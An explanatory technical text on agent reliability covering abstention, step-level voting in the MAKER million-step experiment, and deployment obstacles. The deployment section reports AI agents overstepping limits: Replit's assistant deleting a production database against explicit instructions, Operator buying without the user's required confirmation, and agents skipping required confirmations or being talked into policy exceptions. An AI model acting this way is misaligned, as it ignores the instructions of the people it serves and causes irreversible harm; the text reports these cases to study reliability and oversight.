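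### Delivering nothing

A system can also fail less often by *abstaining* (delivering nothing when no candidate is good enough). A stricter rule for accepting candidates usually makes the delivered results more accurate but leaves more tasks without a result.

The table shows this for a made-up set of 100 questions, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The agent is right in 80% of its runs on 70 of the questions and in 30% of its runs on the other 30. The system makes five runs per question and delivers an answer only if enough runs agree.

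| Runs that must agree | Right answers | Wrong answers | Nothing delivered | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71% |
| 4 of 5 | 53 | 16 | 31 | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 23 | 5 | 72 | 82% |

The best rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loosest rule gives the highest net value. If it does twice as much harm, the middle rule is best, and at three times the harm, the strictest is. Even with the strictest rule, accuracy is only 82%, because nearly all the remaining errors come from questions on which the agent repeats the same mistake. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness on those questions, so a better verifier would help more than a stricter vote.

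Abstention also changes what the other measures mean. If pass^k counts an empty result as a failure, a system that abstains when unsure can score worse than one that always answers. Developers should therefore report the shares of tasks answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

#### Abstention on real bugs

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of abstention on a repair agent at Google. Before the agent starts, a language model estimates from the bug report alone whether the agent is likely to succeed, and the system doesn't attempt a repair if the estimate is too low. After a repair, the system runs the relevant tests. A model then describes what a correct fix should do, without seeing the real fix, and a second call uses this description to accept or reject the patch.

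On 174 human-reported bugs, 11% of single repair attempts succeeded. Filtering raised the success rate among the remaining attempts to 21% with the first kind of abstention alone, 29% with the second alone, and 35% with both. The abstract gives slightly different gains. A stricter combination reached 53% but showed patches for fewer bugs. A reviewer reads about nine patches for each good one at 11%, and about two at 53%.

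The two kinds of abstention work well together because some hard bugs produce patches that the later check would wrongly accept, and declining to attempt those bugs prevents these false positives. This follows from the acceptance formula given earlier, in which an accepted candidate is less likely to be correct when the chance of success is low.

#### Asking the agent how confident it is

A simpler approach is to withhold results when the agent reports low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. On GAIA, withholding the lowest-rated results modestly improved accuracy for most models. On τ-bench, this largely failed. Most models' ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability. However, the test had only 26 tasks, so it could easily have missed a small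 effect.

Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but that isn't enough to decide when to abstain. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to choose which results to withhold.

### A million steps without an error

Long tasks require much higher accuracy per step than short ones. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and practically no chance of completing 1,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting on every step can make an agent accurate enough for a long task, if the task is suitable.

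The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In an earlier study, leading models that had to produce the whole solution mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

The new system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning training. It handled each move separately:

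1. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. It returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because both are signs that the model has become confused.
4. The system samples more responses until one answer leads every other by three votes. The winning position then goes into the prompt for the next move.

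MAKER completed all the moves without a mistake.

#### Why a small lead is enough

Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. Let p be the probability that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same answer.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j + k) · (1 − p)^j. Changing every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j + k) · p^j. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever j is. The total probability of a wrong result is therefore also ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of a right one. The two totals add up to 1, so

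step accuracy = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For a task with s steps, the chance of making no mistake is this value raised to the power s. The table uses p = 0.99 and a million steps.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Average votes per step | Chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
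| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three takes a third more computation and raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. Choosing among finished runs could not have achieved this, because without voting no realistic number of runs would include a perfect one.

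#### Where ordinary work breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that votes on the same step are independent and that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one on every step. A single step that violates either assumption can make the whole task fail. When the wrong answer is more likely, more voting lowers the chance of selecting the right one. If p is 0.4 on a step, for example, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four does so 16% of the time.

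In the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. When they accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those responses removed many of these shared errors. A format check is unlikely to be enough for less uniform work, where runs often fail for the same reason.

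The steps also have to be tiny. Answers count as votes for the same choice only if they match exactly, and long answers seldom do. With p = 0.99 and the same required lead, the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much if each call produced 100 moves instead of one, and about 23,000 times as much if each call produced 1,000. An agent's edit to a program is more like a long answer than a single move, since two correct edits may have few lines in common.

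Finally, somebody has to know the steps in advance. MAKER received the strategy for the puzzle in every prompt, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle. An agent that repairs a bug has to work out the next step by reading the code, and a wrong diagnosis can make every later step pointless, even if the agent carries out each one perfectly. The researchers also tried a version in which the system divides up the task on its own, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, though this is still far from open-ended work.

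### Obstacles in deployment

#### Actions that cannot be undone

Rabanser and colleagues discuss two incidents from 2025 of the kind that average scores hide. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without getting the user's required confirmation. Choosing a better run afterwards would not have restored the database or cancelled the purchase.

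Making several attempts can increase the risk of harm. If each run has a 0.1% chance of deleting a live database, five runs on that database have about a 0.5% chance, regardless of which result the system selects. The attempts need to run in isolated copies or stop before the irreversible step. For example, an agent could prepare several versions of a refund, and the system could issue only the selected one.

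Turn-level selection avoids this multiplication because it executes only one of the proposed actions, but the selector still has to recognise a dangerous one. The evidence on whether selectors can do this is weak. In Bhandari and colleagues' audit of agent behaviour, a judging model flagged risky actions in 10% of Qwen3.6's ordinary runs and about 3% of its runs with selection. For K2-Horizon, the share rose from 3% to about 4% with selection. Neither change was statistically significant, and each set-up had only 36 runs.

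Newer models broke fewer rules in the τ-bench tests by Rabanser and colleagues, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. The researchers calculate a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and they keep it out of their overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't hide a poor safety score. The safety score can still make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99.

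#### Environments that cannot be copied

Best-of-n can't give each run its own copy of a user's computer. Bhandari and colleagues also consider it impractical to make the attempts one after another on the same computer. Each attempt would start with any changes left by the previous one, unless the system could reverse them all.

Conversations have the same limitation. τ-bench can simulate the same customer eight times, but a company can't hold several conversations with a real customer and keep the best one. It can generate several replies at each turn and send one, which is again turn-level selection.

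#### Goals that nobody has written down

Tests and judges can select only for requirements they check. τ-bench, for instance, marks a retail task as solved if the final database is correct and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass without asking the customer to confirm a return, although the company's policy requires it. If one candidate asks and another doesn't, and both end with the same database, a selector that checks only the outcome has no basis for choosing the one that asked.

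Checking the full record can catch such cases once someone has written the rule down, but nobody can list everything a user would object to. Rabanser and colleagues had a model look for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions that a customer had talked the agent into making.

#### Reviewers and the "verified" label

Human review makes imperfect agents usable in many jobs. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant if a person approves its work, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that the same agent may be unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately.

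Selection should make the reviewer's work easier, as it did in the Google study, but reviewers who see a label such as "verified" may check less carefully. Suppose half of an agent's patches are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, ten wrong ones get through. If a verifier reduces the number of wrong patches to ten per 100 but reviewers stop checking, ten still get through.

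It is still unclear how strongly such a label affects reviewers. Cambronero and colleagues measured how many of the patches shown were good, but not how closely people read them. They worry about the opposite problem, that too many bad patches will make developers stop trusting automated changes. A system could reduce both risks by stating what it checked, for example "passes the existing tests; nobody has tested the new behaviour", and by occasionally including a patch known to be wrong to measure whether reviewers still catch it.
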